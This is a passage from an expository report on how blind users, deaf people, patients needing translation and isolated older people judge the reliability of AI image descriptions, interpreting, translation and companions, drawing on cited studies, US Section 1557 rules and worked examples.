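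People in the later interviews were more sceptical. Alharbi's interviewees advised newcomers to play with the apps but not rely on them. People told Tang and colleagues that they would never use AI for anything important, and they were sceptical of human helpers too. Dey and colleagues describe their participants' attitude as "calibrated skepticism". But none of these three studies compared what people believed about an app with how often it was right, so they don't show whether the scepticism was calibrated.

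Recruitment probably explains part of the contrast. Alharbi's team recruited through the National Federation of the Blind and interviewed only people who used such apps at least weekly. Dey's team recruited mainly through the same organisation and picked 19 of 33 volunteers for their experience with AI. Tang's team found people through professional contacts and the American Foundation for the Blind. All three samples favour skilled, well-connected users. Hong and Kacorri recruited through campus mailing lists and local organisations. Their participants' average age was 54, and most had heard of machine learning but did not know what it does. A blind person who lives alone and belongs to no organisation is unlikely to appear in any of these studies, yet may have the worst alternatives to relying on AI.

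But recruitment can't explain everything. Several of the six people MacLeod's team watched had a background in software, and in the online experiment neither education nor technical skill predicted trust in the captions. Adnin and Das recruited in much the same way as the other interviewers but got different answers. Their participants knew that AI invents things, but tended to play down how often it happens and how much it matters. Several put the accuracy of ChatGPT's broad statements at 90% or higher. Even the sceptics tended to trust Be My AI's descriptions of images, partly because the descriptions were detailed and partly because the app spared them from asking a sighted person.

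That last reason looks like motivated trust. Independence is a good reason to use an app, but it isn't evidence that the app is accurate. An interview can't show whether people confused their reasons for using the app with evidence of its accuracy, or simply mentioned both when asked why they used it.

The most likely explanation for the conflict is that a person's general opinion of AI is separate from their ability to catch a particular error. Someone may know that one label in four is wrong without knowing which one. The woman with the skateboarder had a sensible policy but didn't apply it, because once she had explained the caption to herself, nothing about it seemed wrong. The same gap appears with newer models. In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) asked 15 blind and low-vision people how reliable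 AI image descriptions are in general, and the average rating was 4.56 out of 7. When the same people heard single descriptions of particular images, they rated them 5.78 on average, although the researchers had picked images that are difficult for models to describe.

Interviews also make users look better at detecting errors than they are, because people can describe only the errors they noticed. One of Tang's participants recalled that Seeing AI identified a packet of macaroni cheese as a hot pie, and that he realised the mistake just before he put it in the microwave. If he hadn't realised, he might never have reported the error.

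### Checking without sight

Blind users have worked out several ways to check a description, each of which misses certain errors.

Many blind people start by trying an app on things they already know. One man tested Be My AI in his regular bar, heard it list brands the bar didn't sell, and concluded that it fills gaps with guesses. Such tests let people learn roughly how good an app is without putting themselves at risk, but they can't show whether a later answer is right. How well an app identifies bottles in a bar may not predict how well it reads the dose on a medicine box. The results can also go out of date, as one of Tang's participants felt that the models changed almost daily.

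Some image descriptions are hard for a blind person to test alone. A blind member of Tang's research team switched the buttons on a radiator panel on and off to see whether Be My AI would detect the change. He learned only later, from his partner, that the app had been describing a green light on a button that was not lit.

Blind people can use touch, sound and context to check a particular answer. They shake cans to tell beans from tomatoes. One man refused to believe that a packet was ice cream because he could feel corn on the cob through the cellophane. Experienced users also correct errors in text almost without thinking, such as recognizing that "dot corn" at the end of a web address should be "dot com".

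All these checks compare the answer with what the user expects, so they catch absurd errors but miss plausible ones. A user can tell chicken broth from diced tomatoes by shaking the can, but Coca-Cola and Diet Coke cans feel identical. The Seeing AI app read "10/01" on a work document as 1 October instead of 10 January, and either date would have made sense. If a model reads 8 mg on a box as 6 mg, the user can't detect the error by feeling the box or from how the sentence sounds.

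Fluent and detailed descriptions make plausible errors harder to suspect. When Chen's participants heard a single description, their most common complaint was missing detail. One participant judged a chart description very reliable because it sounded factual and never used the word "perhaps", though it was among the least accurate in the study. By those standards, a description with an invented detail seems better than one that leaves the detail out.

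Omissions are even harder to catch. Seeing AI can read out every question on a form without mentioning that there are boxes to tick. In *Beyond Being Accurate* (Kim, Oskiper and colleagues, 2026), sighted researchers played the part of an AI and described 3D computer models to ten blind and low-vision people. The descriptions gave people a fair general impression but not enough to say how they wanted to change the model, because that depended on features they didn't know to ask about. Similarly, someone who asks for the dose on a label may never ask whether there is a warning underneath.

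The third method is to ask again, in the same app or another one. Asking the same app is a weak check because the user only gets another answer from the same source. One of Adnin and Das's participants asked Be My AI whether it was sure that a dog in a sample picture was a Rottweiler, and it confidently repeated the claim. He learned more when he told it to prove that the animal was a guide dog. It replied that it had assumed so because the man in the picture had a white cane.

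Checking a description with a second app can reveal a conflict but may not show which app is right. When one user photographed a room, one app reported a clock and another reported a hat. Checking also takes work, and poor design adds to it. Be My AI discarded the conversation about an image when the user left it, and one of Dey's interviewees couldn't find an AI's answer on the screen to copy it.

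How much reassurance a user should take from two apps agreeing depends on whether the apps make the same mistakes. Suppose each misreads one dose in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, both misread the same label only 1% of the time. Even if they always give the same wrong dose when that happens, only about 1.2% of the answers they agree on are wrong. But if half of each app's mistakes come from something that misleads both in the same way, such as glare across a digit, and their other mistakes never coincide, about 5.6% of the answers they agree on are wrong.

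These numbers are invented, but apps do share causes of error. They receive the same blurred or badly framed photo, and they may run on the same model. Be My AI used OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2025, so a person who checked its description against ChatGPT's may have been using the same model twice.

Asking a sighted person is the strongest check in most cases, and blind people do it both casually and when a lot is at stake. One woman asks whoever drives her to university what colour her shirt is, to see whether the app was right. But sighted people can also go along with an AI's mistake. A participant in Tang's study recounted a post about an Aira agent who confirmed an AI's description of someone's hands resting on a braille book. The object looked more like a sheet of candy buttons, small sweets stuck to paper. The account doesn't make clear whether the agent had already heard the AI's description,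 in which case the second opinion was not independent.

Using AI for small matters and asking people about important ones is sensible, and most of Dey's participants seem to do some version of this. But as Dey and colleagues point out, users must know in advance which questions will turn out to be important. They add that errors are easiest to spot when users have independent knowledge, but people often turn to AI because they have none.

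Sometimes the best way to check an answer is to act on it where a mistake would do no harm. A teacher asked Be My AI for the extension number of his new office phone so that he could give it to his family for emergencies. He dialled it first and reached the school counsellor instead. Testing a dose of medicine this way would not be safe.

### Showing users where models disagree

If comparing apps is useful but tiring, software could do the comparing. Chen and colleagues built a system that sends the user's photo and question to three models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, three times each. It can present the nine answers in three ways:

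- a plain list of all nine
- a merged description that puts the alternatives side by side, such as a table top of "marble or glass or wood", and can add how many answers support each
- a short summary of what the models agree on, where they disagree, and what only one of them mentions

Another model writes the merged description by splitting the nine answers into single claims, grouping the claims about the same thing, and joining conflicting ones with "or".

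The 15 participants all used screen readers and had experience with AI descriptions. Each was given nine images, mostly photos taken by blind people, along with questions such as what a container held. They heard a single description for three images, the list for another three, and the merged description with the summary for the rest. They had up to four minutes per image to point out unreliable claims, which the researchers defined as those that were false, speculative or a matter of opinion.

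In the table, correct flags are false or speculative claims that participants called unreliable, and false flags are claims they wrongly doubted. Both columns exclude remarks about opinions and a few irrelevant comments.

| What participants heard | Flags per image | Correct flags | False flags | Share correct | Rated reliability (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One description | 0.53 | 18 | 5 | 78% | 5.78 |
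| List of nine | 2.24 | 69 | 17 | 80% | 4.76 |
| Merged description and summary | 2.62 | 91 | 13 | 88% | 3.93 |

People flagged 4.2 times as many claims with the list as with one description, and 4.9 times as many with the merged description and summary. Eleven of the 15 liked the summary best. Most found the list exhausting, since a screen reader reads it from top to bottom and the listener has to remember the earlier answers.

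The system did more than lower trust, because it directed people's doubts to claims that deserved them. General suspicion would also have produced more flags and lower ratings, but people should then have doubted true claims as well, and the share of correct flags should have fallen. Instead, that share held steady or rose. The rise from 78% to 88% could be chance, since the first row has only 23 flags, but there is no sign that people were flagging at random. Flags on plainly false claims rose ninefold, from 7 to 63.

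The 4.9-fold figure still overstates how much better people became at finding errors, because nine descriptions contain more false claims than one. If one description has two errors and all nine have ten in total, a person who finds half of them each time will go from finding one error to finding five without getting any better at it. The study reports how many errors people found but not how many there were, so the share they found is unknown.

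When participants heard several answers, about 95% of their flags were based on an inconsistency between them. If one model describes a bed and another an armchair, the listener knows that at least one is wrong, but not which. This helps someone who can ask a neighbour, but like any check, it is less useful to a user with no other source of help. Users can sometimes settle the matter themselves. One participant noted that the models gave different answers about whether a medicine bottle was square or round, and that with the bottle in his hand he would know which model to doubt.

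The method can't reveal an error that all the models make. It may make such errors harder to catch, because the summary lists them under agreements, and one participant said she felt "pretty secure" about those. It can also cast doubt on true statements. One person flagged a correct detail about Romania on a map because only some of the models had mentioned it.

It is unclear whether the fall in rated reliability from 5.78 to 3.93 made people's trust more accurate, because the researchers had no measure of the descriptions' true reliability on the same seven-point scale. The lower rating may well have been more accurate for these deliberately difficult images. With a sharp photo of a printed label, the same drop could lead a person to reject a correct answer they needed. Participants had also been told to look for problems and had minutes to do it, whereas someone cooking dinner might not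 listen past the first line.

### Guesses that sound like knowledge

A simpler remedy is for the model to withhold an answer when its confidence is low. The app in Hong and Kacorri's experiment displayed "Don't know" whenever its confidence fell below a set level. People then turned the object, moved it or changed the angle, and tried again until they got a label. But about a quarter of the labels they eventually got were still wrong.

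Researchers at the University of Copenhagen and Heriot-Watt University tested whether newer models decline to answer when they should. *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* (Hildebrandt, 2026) describes how they first asked what blind and visually impaired people need from AI, in a questionnaire that 106 people answered. They used the answers to build five sets of tests, covering subjects such as packaging, pictures in messages, braille, assistive devices and short videos. They then ran 13 freely available models on the tests, which included questions that could not be answered from the image or video.

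The models did best on simple questions with clear images. On harder ones, they often made up plausible details and gave no sign of doubt. Anders Søgaard, one of the lead researchers, said that "the most difficult questions receive the most confident answers". If so, a confident tone is misleading on hard questions, and the listeners who treat hedging as a warning sign will be reassured by answers that are more likely to be wrong. Most of the models struggled to read braille from a photo, and they recognised everyday objects more readily than the equipment many blind people use. Someone who has tested an app on groceries could therefore overestimate how well it will read a braille label.

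Hildebrandt gives no error rates, and none of the other studies shows how often the models blind people now use are wrong. Hong and Kacorri's 24% comes from a small recogniser they built for the experiment. Chen's team chose difficult images, and companies have since replaced the models it tested. The Copenhagen tests, presented in 2025, also used models that are now old. Today's models almost certainly make fewer mistakes, but the improvement probably varies with the task. Alharbi's team cites estimates that commercial text recognition was 99% accurate on printed English but less than 75% accurate on printed Arabic, so a single average would have misled readers of either language.

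A useful figure would cover one task at a time, such as reading expiry dates from photos blind people took themselves, and would count wrong answers separately from refusals to answer. Better models won't necessarily make the remaining errors easier to catch. If developers remove the absurd mistakes first, a larger share of the rest will sound right, and users will have fewer reminders to check.

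### Errors that nobody reports

When a relative misreads a label, the blind person can ask them to look again, and the relative usually learns of the mistake if it causes trouble. An app's developer may never hear of its mistakes, because users who blame themselves take another photo and have no reason to complain. Adnin and Das found that users first blamed their own photo for a bad description. When Be My AI's description swapped the objects in a man's left and right hands, one participant wondered whether the upload had flipped the picture, which it hadn't. Another said "It's my fault" about the poor answers he got to his written questions.

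Those who do blame the app have few good ways to report its errors. Some type corrections into the chat, believing this teaches the model. One of Alharbi's interviewees questioned Be My AI when it described her white cane as a hiking pole, but it kept making the same mistake. Others thought reporting errors was unpaid work, or doubted it would achieve anything. One man willingly rated the volunteers on Be My Eyes, because ratings keep people accountable, but he couldn't see how anyone would hold an automated app accountable.

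The error reports that developers do receive will mislead them about which errors occur. People can report only the errors they notice, which was about half of them in Hong and Kacorri's experiment, and the ones they notice tend to be absurd. A woman whose app identified her cat as a rattlesnake knew at once that it was wrong, but someone who hears 6 mg instead of 8 mg has no reason to suspect an error and so won't report it.

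## Deaf people, patients who need translation, and machine interpreting

Blind people usually choose their own label-reading app, but deaf employees and patients who speak little English usually get whatever interpreting or translation their employer or hospital has arranged. They also have few ways of telling how accurate it is. A deaf lecturer can't hear what the interpreter says in English, and a patient who reads only Somali can't compare a Somali discharge sheet with the English original. The same problem existed with human interpreters long before AI, and deaf professionals have found ways of dealing with it.

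### How deaf professionals judge an interpreter

When a deaf academic lectures in sign language, an interpreter speaks English for the students who don't sign. Holcomb and Smith (2018), in *Going Beyond Trust*, write that the most common advice to deaf professionals in this situation is to trust the interpreter. They reject that advice because too much depends on the interpreter's work, including the students' test scores and the lecturer's evaluations, promotion and reputation.

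In *Deaf academics' perceptions of 'trust' in relationships with signed language interpreters*, seven deaf academics (O'Brien, Hodge and colleagues, 2023) analysed their own experiences with interpreters of British Sign Language. Interpreters often call trust a precondition for working together, but the seven concluded that the concept was not useful for their purposes. They assess an interpreter's values, competencies and performance instead. This is a way of calibrating trust, so they seem to object only to trust that comes before any evidence.

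Some deaf people do name trust as a reason for choosing an interpreter. For *Deaf leaders' strategies for working with signed language interpreters*, Haug, Bontempo and colleagues interviewed 14 prominent deaf people in seven countries. One from the Netherlands called trust the most important thing. But a Swiss leader explained trust partly as knowing that the interpreter would say so at once when she didn't understand something. A client can observe that over a few meetings, so the disagreement may be smaller than it looks.

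These leaders also looked for other signs of an interpreter's values, such as a positive attitude and involvement in the deaf community. De Meulder and Carmichael (2020), in *The benefits of seeing a transcript*, suggest making sure of an interpreter's competence by providing the full text of a talk and a list of technical terms, and by rehearsing together. During the talk, a second interpreter can sign back what the first one is saying, or the speaker can read live captions. Four of Haug's 14 leaders watched how the audience reacted, and two lip-read the interpreter.

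The most thorough way to check an interpreter's work is to read a transcript afterwards. De Meulder, a deaf academic, and Carmichael, one of her regular interpreters, obtained a transcript of the English he had spoken during her keynote at a 2019 congress in Paris. She was happy with it, but at one point he had said "United Nations" where she had signed "United States", a mistake that would have sounded plausible to the audience. They warn that a new interpreter might take being recorded as an insult. They recommend it only where some trust already exists, so some of the best evidence about an interpreter is hard to get without trust.

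Checking is no easier when the interpreter signs to the deaf person. The deaf person can judge whether the signing is fluent and fits what they know of the subject, but an Irish leader could not tell whether it matched the speaker's tone. Haug and colleagues worry about deaf people in hospitals and police interviews, who may not know the subject well enough to fill the gaps.

Judging an interpreter's reliability is more useful to people who can change interpreters. One deaf leader in Australia gives an interpreter a second chance but not a third. A British leader said that when nobody else was available, "I just have to put up with that." In an earlier Australian survey of 31 deaf people, cited by Haug and colleagues, those who could choose their interpreter rated their satisfaction at 6.2 out of 7, compared with about 5 for those who couldn't. Those without a choice also got less qualified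 interpreters, so choice may not explain the whole difference.

### Which checks work on software

A translation tool's competence is easier to test than a human interpreter's. A hospital can run the same thousand sentences through the tool in every language it serves and record the results without offending anyone. The hospital has to do this testing because patients first use the tool at their appointment, and it has to test again whenever the company changes the software.

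A machine has no direct equivalent of a human interpreter's values. Patients would instead need to know who keeps the recording of their consultation and whether the hospital bought the tool for its accuracy or its low price, but they can rarely find out either.

People's reactions still help them judge how well the system translates. If the doctor's answer has nothing to do with the patient's question, both may suspect the translation, but they usually can't confirm the error because neither knows the other's language. A human interpreter who doesn't understand may look confused or interrupt. Software that always produces a fluent sentence gives no such warning, although developers could make it ask a speaker to repeat something.

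Patients can also check a translation by having it translated back into the original language. In *Machine Translation for Sign Languages*, Mercanoglu Sincan, Pelykh and colleagues (2026) explain that this is a weak test because an error may come from either translation, and because the test can reward output that a machine can read but a person finds unnatural. An English word that the tool failed to translate may also come back intact and look correct. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (2026) examines whether high scores in languages with little training data reflect real translation or leftover English. A second translation tool helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first, as with blind users' label-reading apps.

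Patients can't drop the tool after a second failure, because the hospital chose it. They therefore can't use most of the checks that work on software, though the hospital can.

### Captions, signing avatars and AI interpreters in 2026

Researchers have measured captions most carefully. Thompson, Waller and colleagues (2026), in *Are Caption Metrics Broken?*, showed 70 clips of live American television to 216 people who regularly use captions, most of them deaf or hard of hearing. Each clip had either its original broadcast captions, probably produced by people in most cases, or automatic ones from speech recognition software. Both kinds appeared either in time with the sound or with a typical delay, usually 7 to 12 seconds for broadcast captions and about two seconds for automatic ones.

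| | Broadcast captions | Automatic captions |
|---|---|---|
| Word error rate | 33.8% | 17.2% |
| Average NER score (98 or above is good) | 95.3 | 94.3 |
| Clips with a good NER score | 11 of 70 | 4 of 70 |
| Viewers' rating without delay (out of 7) | 5.09 | 5.20 |
| Viewers' rating with typical delay (out of 7) | 3.66 | 4.81 |

The word error rate counts every missing, wrong or added word equally. For the NER score, trained evaluators weigh errors by seriousness and also consider punctuation and speaker labels. Broadcast captions often dropped whole stretches of speech, while automatic ones had trouble with names, punctuation and speaker labels. Automatic captions therefore look twice as good by word error rate but slightly worse by NER score. Both measures matched viewers' ratings less closely for automatic captions than for broadcast ones. A hospital can learn little from a low word error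 rate about how well captioning software will serve deaf patients.

Viewers' ratings, like blind users' error reports, reflect only the errors that people notice. A deaf viewer can see that captions are late or garbled, but cannot tell when a plausible caption is something the speaker never said. Hard-of-hearing and hearing participants lowered their ratings for delayed captions more than deaf participants did, perhaps because they could hear some of the sound and notice that the captions lagged behind it.

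Captions also work in only one direction. They show a deaf patient what the doctor says, but a patient who replies by voice needs software that recognises deaf speech. In *Deaf and Hard of Hearing Access to Intelligent Personal Assistants* (2026), Amazon's Alexa recognised the speech of some deaf speakers but not others. One participant struggled to get the assistant to recognise their voice, although hearing colleagues in their government job had understood them.

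Sign language software is much further behind. Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues report that the best models can't yet translate in real time at high quality, and that researchers have no agreed measure of whether an avatar's signing is understandable. A word error rate would miss much of the grammar. Raised eyebrows can turn a statement into a yes-or-no question, and a shake of the head can make a sentence negative without any sign for "not". Most leading systems don't treat expression or head position as a separate input. If a system missed the head shake, it could translate a patient's denial of chest pain as a report of chest pain. Training data is also scarce, and a standard test for these systems consists of German television weather forecasts.

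Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues accept avatars for uses such as transport announcements, if deaf experts check the quality. For health consultations, legal interviews and immigration hearings, they say AI is never an adequate replacement for a qualified interpreter. The technical evidence supports this for today's systems, but it can't show that future systems will also be inadequate. Their concern that deaf people could end up in a two-tier system, with human interpreters for some and cheap software for others, would still apply if the software improved.

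AI interpreting between spoken languages has already reached hospitals. Monash Health, an Australian hospital network where about 45% of patients speak a language other than English at home, is testing a live translation tool in ten languages (Lagonsin, 2026, *Monash Health trials Heidi AI translation in hospitals*). The network is developing the tool with the company that makes it, so it has a stake in the product it is evaluating. The interpreting provider Equiti bought an AI company to combine instant AI interpreting with its human interpreters, who cover more than 250 languages (Pennic, 2026, *Equiti Acquires Lexi AI*). That could give patients a real fallback, provided they can call in the human interpreter themselves.

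Emerson (2026), in *Lost in translation*, a newspaper column on health care in Northern Ireland, argues that if AI translation can work in an emergency department, it can succeed in most places. Emergency departments are noisy and rushed, but at three in the morning the alternative may be hand gestures, so even a mediocre tool is worth using. A clinic that books appointments weeks ahead can also book an interpreter, so using the same tool there could leave patients worse off.

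### How cheap tools can weaken the right to an interpreter

Many deaf people have good reasons to want AI interpreting. De Meulder (2025), in *Deaf in AI*, describes a well-educated deaf acquaintance who was tired of the logistics, prejudice and loss of privacy that come with interpreters, and who hoped that AI "might finally free us from this system". A deaf person who phones a doctor through an interpreter has to share private medical information with a stranger. Software is often free and works at any hour, and using it doesn't take the preparation and tact that working with interpreters does.

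Interpreters are also scarce in many places. De Meulder cites a wave of retirements in Sweden and a shortage in Germany, although Finland has so many interpreters that some fear for their jobs. Most deaf people worldwide have limited or no access to interpreters. Their views are less well known because, as *Nothing about us without us* (2025) points out, earlier surveys on sign language technology mostly covered Western countries and users of American Sign Language.

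De Meulder worries about what happens to people who now have a right to an interpreter. She uses "slippery slope rights" to describe arrangements that deaf people at first reject as inadequate but that later become normal. Her example is video interpreting in hospitals. Deaf people objected that the technology was unreliable and made privacy and trust harder, but health care providers now consider it acceptable in some situations. News 12's *Deaf community advocates raise concerns about virtual interpreters in healthcare* (2026) suggests that the objections persist.

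She thinks AI could be the next step. In some European countries, young deaf adults who have used up their allotted interpreting hours are increasingly told to use speech-to-text apps. Developers also cite her criticism of human interpreting as a reason to build AI tools. She says her evidence about the young adults is anecdotal. It doesn't show how common the practice is or whether any government has cut interpreting hours because of the apps.

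The mechanism is plausible, though, and would be hard to spot. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that a right answer is worth 100 to a patient and a wrong one is worth -100, and that seeing the doctor with a human interpreter is worth 60. An AI interpreter that is right 70% of the time is worth 40 on average, so patients who have a choice refuse it. If the hospital then cancels its interpreting contract and the alternative falls to 0, they all accept it. A manager who took usage as a sign of approval would think the change had been a success, even though each patient is worse off by 20.

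For a patient who never had an interpreter, the same tool is a gain of 40. De Meulder and the enthusiasts can therefore both be right about different people, because the tool's effect depends on whether it is provided in addition to interpreters or instead of them.

Satisfaction surveys might not show whether patients' trust is well calibrated either. According to *Beyond translation*, a review of AI interpreting in health care, patients often feel reassured by even imperfect AI interpreting, while clinicians worry about errors and lost nuance. Patients may be glad to communicate at all, and motivated trust could add to their confidence.

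Replacing interpreters with software may save a hospital less than the difference in price suggests, because access to interpreters can reduce readmissions. Youdelman and de Kervor (2025), in *What is Required Under Title VI and Section 1557*, cite a 2017 study in which easier access to interpreters reduced readmissions and saved an estimated $161,404 per hospital each month, after paying for the interpreters.

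### The US rule on machine translation

US law limits how far hospitals can rely on unchecked machine translation. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health care law, bans several kinds of discrimination in health programmes, including against people with limited English. It covers almost every US hospital, clinic and insurer. More than 25 million people in the United States have limited English.

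The regulation on translation is 45 CFR 92.201, and its paragraph (c)(3) deals with machine translation. A qualified human translator must review the output if any one of these conditions holds:

- the text is critical to the person's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care
- accuracy is essential
- the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language

Nguyen (2026) says in a law firm's guide, *AI In Healthcare Translation And Interpretive Services*, that many health care documents are likely to meet at least one condition. A discharge sheet that explains when to take a drug and when to come back would almost certainly qualify.

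It is less clear whether the paragraph covers live speech. The US health department's Office for Civil Rights, which enforces the rule, described machine translation as "text based" in a letter to health organisations, *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024). Youdelman and de Kervor, writing for the National Health Law Program, an advocacy group, think it includes speech. Even if it does, a human could hardly review an AI interpreter's sentences during a consultation. But another paragraph requires hospitals to offer a qualified interpreter whenever the rules call for interpreting, and a qualified interpreter must have proven language skills and follow the profession's ethics. Nguyen finds that the rules neither clearly include nor exclude AI, so a hospital that offers only an AI interpreter takes a legal risk.

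The rule also doesn't require hospitals to tell patients that a machine translated their documents, or to have a human review every machine translation. The Office for Civil Rights declined to add either requirement in 2024. Its nonbinding letter later that year advised hospitals to warn patients about possible errors in machine translations that don't need human review. It doesn't recommend a warning for critical documents, presumably because a translator should have checked them. If the hospital skips that check, the patient has no way of knowing. The letter also allows emergency crews to use machine translation when nothing else is available, as long as a translator checks it as soon as practicable.

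The rule also does not set a minimum accuracy or require hospitals to test a tool in each language. In practice, the hospital decides whether a text is important enough to need review, at least until someone complains.

Enforcement depends heavily on complaints, but patients who can't read the original text are unlikely to know they have anything to complain about. The Office for Civil Rights can investigate, and it judges each case separately, giving most weight to how important the communication was. Patients can sue in some circumstances. Organisations with at least 15 employees must have a grievance procedure, and hospitals must advertise free language help in the 15 languages that people with limited English most often speak in their state.

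The paragraph was still in force on 20 July 2026, according to eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, the government's online edition of the regulation. Courts had suspended some provisions of the 2024 rule by then, but the letter acknowledging those decisions still told hospitals to implement the language provisions fully by July 2025. Youdelman and de Kervor say the 2025 executive order that made English the official language does not affect these duties.

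Some states require more disclosure. Texas requires health services to disclose their use of AI, and California requires AI communications that no human has reviewed to carry a disclaimer. A California bill that was pending in May 2026 would stop unreviewed AI from counting as a qualified interpreter or translator.

### One hospital's discharge instructions in four languages

*Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* compared AI and professional translations of the instructions that patients take home from the hospital, using 148 sections in each of four languages. Professional translators scored the translations without knowing which were by AI, and the study counted the errors that could affect a patient's care.

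| Language | Sections with such an error, AI | Sections with such an error, professional | Whole instruction sets with such an error, AI | Whole instruction sets with such an error, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

A hospital could easily miss the difference between languages. If 85% of its translated sections were in Spanish and 5% in each of the others, about 15% of all sections would contain such an error, even though Somali patients would almost never get a set of instructions without one. Spanish speakers could reasonably rely on the tool, but a Somali speaker might do better with a phone call to an interpreter and no written translation.

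Other studies report better results, partly because they measure accuracy by sentence rather than by section. *Beyond translation* cites a 2025 test in which ChatGPT and Google Translate got more than 90% of sentences right in both Spanish and Chinese. But if 90% of sentences are right and errors occur at random, 52% of seven-sentence sections will contain at least one error. The tests also used different tools and different definitions of an error, so the figures may conflict less than they seem to.

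Current models are much better than the ones in most of these studies. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, for example, tested chatbots in September 2024. *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet translated 100 sets of instructions accurately. That is good news for Spanish speakers, but Spanish already had the fewest errors. Evidence about current models would be more useful for Somali or Haitian Creole, in which earlier tools made more serious errors than professional translators did.

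Under the federal rule, a qualified translator must check the Somali instructions before the patient gets them. To match the professionals' error rate, the translator would have to correct 86% of the AI's faulty sections without adding new errors, compared with 67% for Vietnamese. Reviewing the Somali version would be close to translating it again, so the AI would save little work in the language where translators are probably hardest to find.

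If the patient is ready to leave on a Saturday night and no Somali translator is working, an interpreter can explain the English instructions in Somali over the phone, and the hospital can send a checked translation later. This is better than printing the AI version unchecked, as the hospital may be tempted to do, because the patient can ask the interpreter about anything that sounds wrong.

If the hospital prints the unchecked version instead, no one may ever discover the error. A patient who takes the wrong dose may blame their own memory, and a doctor who sees them again may conclude that they ignored the instructions. The hospital can find such errors without waiting for a complaint by paying translators to check a random sample in every language. In the study, a random sample of ten Vietnamese sections would have had a more than 99% chance of including at least one error that could affect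 care.

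## Older people living alone and AI companions

Public agencies now give AI companions to older people who live alone, some of whom would otherwise go all day without a conversation. Much of what a companion tells them is about itself, such as that it waited for them, remembers them, or will phone someone if they fall. They have nothing to check these claims against, whereas a translator can check a translated discharge sheet against the English original.

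### Who provides the devices and what they do

ElliQ is a tabletop robot that looks like a small lamp beside a touch screen. Its maker, the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, designed it to speak first. *Forget Gen Z* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes how it lights up when someone enters the room, suggests stretching exercises, gives medication reminders and connects calls to approved relatives. Private customers pay $250 to start and at least $40 a month. In New York, the state's Office for the Aging pays, and local agencies distribute the robot to older people who qualify. It needs stable Wi-Fi and, according to Hoodline (2026), works only in English, which excludes older New Yorkers who speak little English.

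ElliQ can also call for help. Fortune (2023) describes a widow who fell in her TV room and called out. The robot picked up her voice and dialled a neighbour, then her daughter in another state.

In South Korea, local governments give people who live alone a soft doll called Hyodol. About 14,500 are in use, including some in nursing homes, according to Geo News' *In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* (2026). The doll acts like a grandchild who needs looking after. It uses ChatGPT for open conversation, but the company's head, Kim Ji-hee, wrote some of its lines. One greets a user who has just come home: "Grandma, where have you been? I waited for you all day." The doll also asks users to pat its head or share a snack. Kim reasons that many older Koreans spent their lives providing for a family and feel empty once nobody needs them.

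Hyodol also collects information, asking every day about mood, pain, meals, medicine and sleep. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Socially Assistive Robot Hyodol for Depressive Symptoms of Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, explain that staff from local welfare centres show people how to use the doll, and that the monitoring data go to those centres and to the user's guardians. *Detection of depression risk among older adults using home-deployed socially assistive robots* describes a model for detecting depression risk from such data. The model caught most of the people at risk but raised many false alarms. These take up welfare workers' time, although someone who gets few visitors may not mind an unnecessary visit.

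South Korea's CareCall works over an ordinary telephone. Its developers noted that only 37.8% of South Koreans over 70 had a smartphone in 2018. *CareCall* (2020) describes the system's original job, calling people in South Korea and Japan who were in quarantine after contact with a COVID-19 patient. In the city of Seongnam, it had a false positive rate of 0.9% and missed one case. It later became a service that phones socially isolated people, with human staff monitoring the calls. This job is harder because people may not say they have stopped eating as readily as they report a fever.

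An older person can turn down any of these services, but the agency chooses the product and decides how much help there is when it breaks. Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues (2024), in *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness*, say that programmes need a support line and technicians who can visit. In Mikhail (2025), *The reality of AI's promise to curb older adults' loneliness*, the bioethicist Nancy Berlinger says that without them, technical support will fall to a family caregiver, and that the people who most need a companion may not have a caregiver.

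### Having nobody and not wanting to be a burden

Bang Chun-ja, a 78-year-old Hyodol user who spoke to the AFP news agency, lives alone and has limited contact with her daughter, who lives far away and is in poor health herself. Brenda Lam, a 69-year-old retired banker in Singapore interviewed by Mikhail, has family and friends close by. She uses a chatbot when friends are busy, and because "we cannot rely too much on family members". Both might say in a survey that they turn to AI for company, even though Lam has more people she could call if she were willing to trouble them.

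Younger people give similar reasons. A participant in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study of young adults with AI partners, liked getting her "socialization for the day" without feeling that she had bothered anybody. Another worried about boring friends and family with her problems and tried not to talk to them too much, "even though I probably should".

An older person who fears being a burden may be wrong about how others feel. Suppose an evening with a chatbot is worth 30 points to her, and a phone call to a friend is worth 60 if the friend is glad to hear from her and −20 if not. Calling is the better choice if the chance that the friend will be glad is above 62.5%. If she thinks the chance is 50% when it is really 90%, she stays with the chatbot and loses 22 points an evening on average. Because she doesn't call, she never learns that she was wrong. Her trust in the chatbot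 may be perfectly calibrated even though she misjudges her friend.

A companion can help with this by encouraging her to ring. *Can AI Help Older Adults Age Well?*, a guide from the American ageing charity NCOA, describes Meela, an AI companion at a home for older people in the Bronx. Meela's developers programmed it to steer residents towards group activities and other people. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* (Zhang and Qin, 2026) summarises interviews with 18 older people whose children had left home. The uses they described for chatbots included reconnecting with other people. Encouragement does much less for someone like Bang, who would need a new visitor.

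Many people have someone to talk to at some hours and no one at others. A friend who would welcome a call at noon may not be available at three in the morning, and using an AI companion only at those times takes nothing away from the friendship.

### What the user needs to be right about

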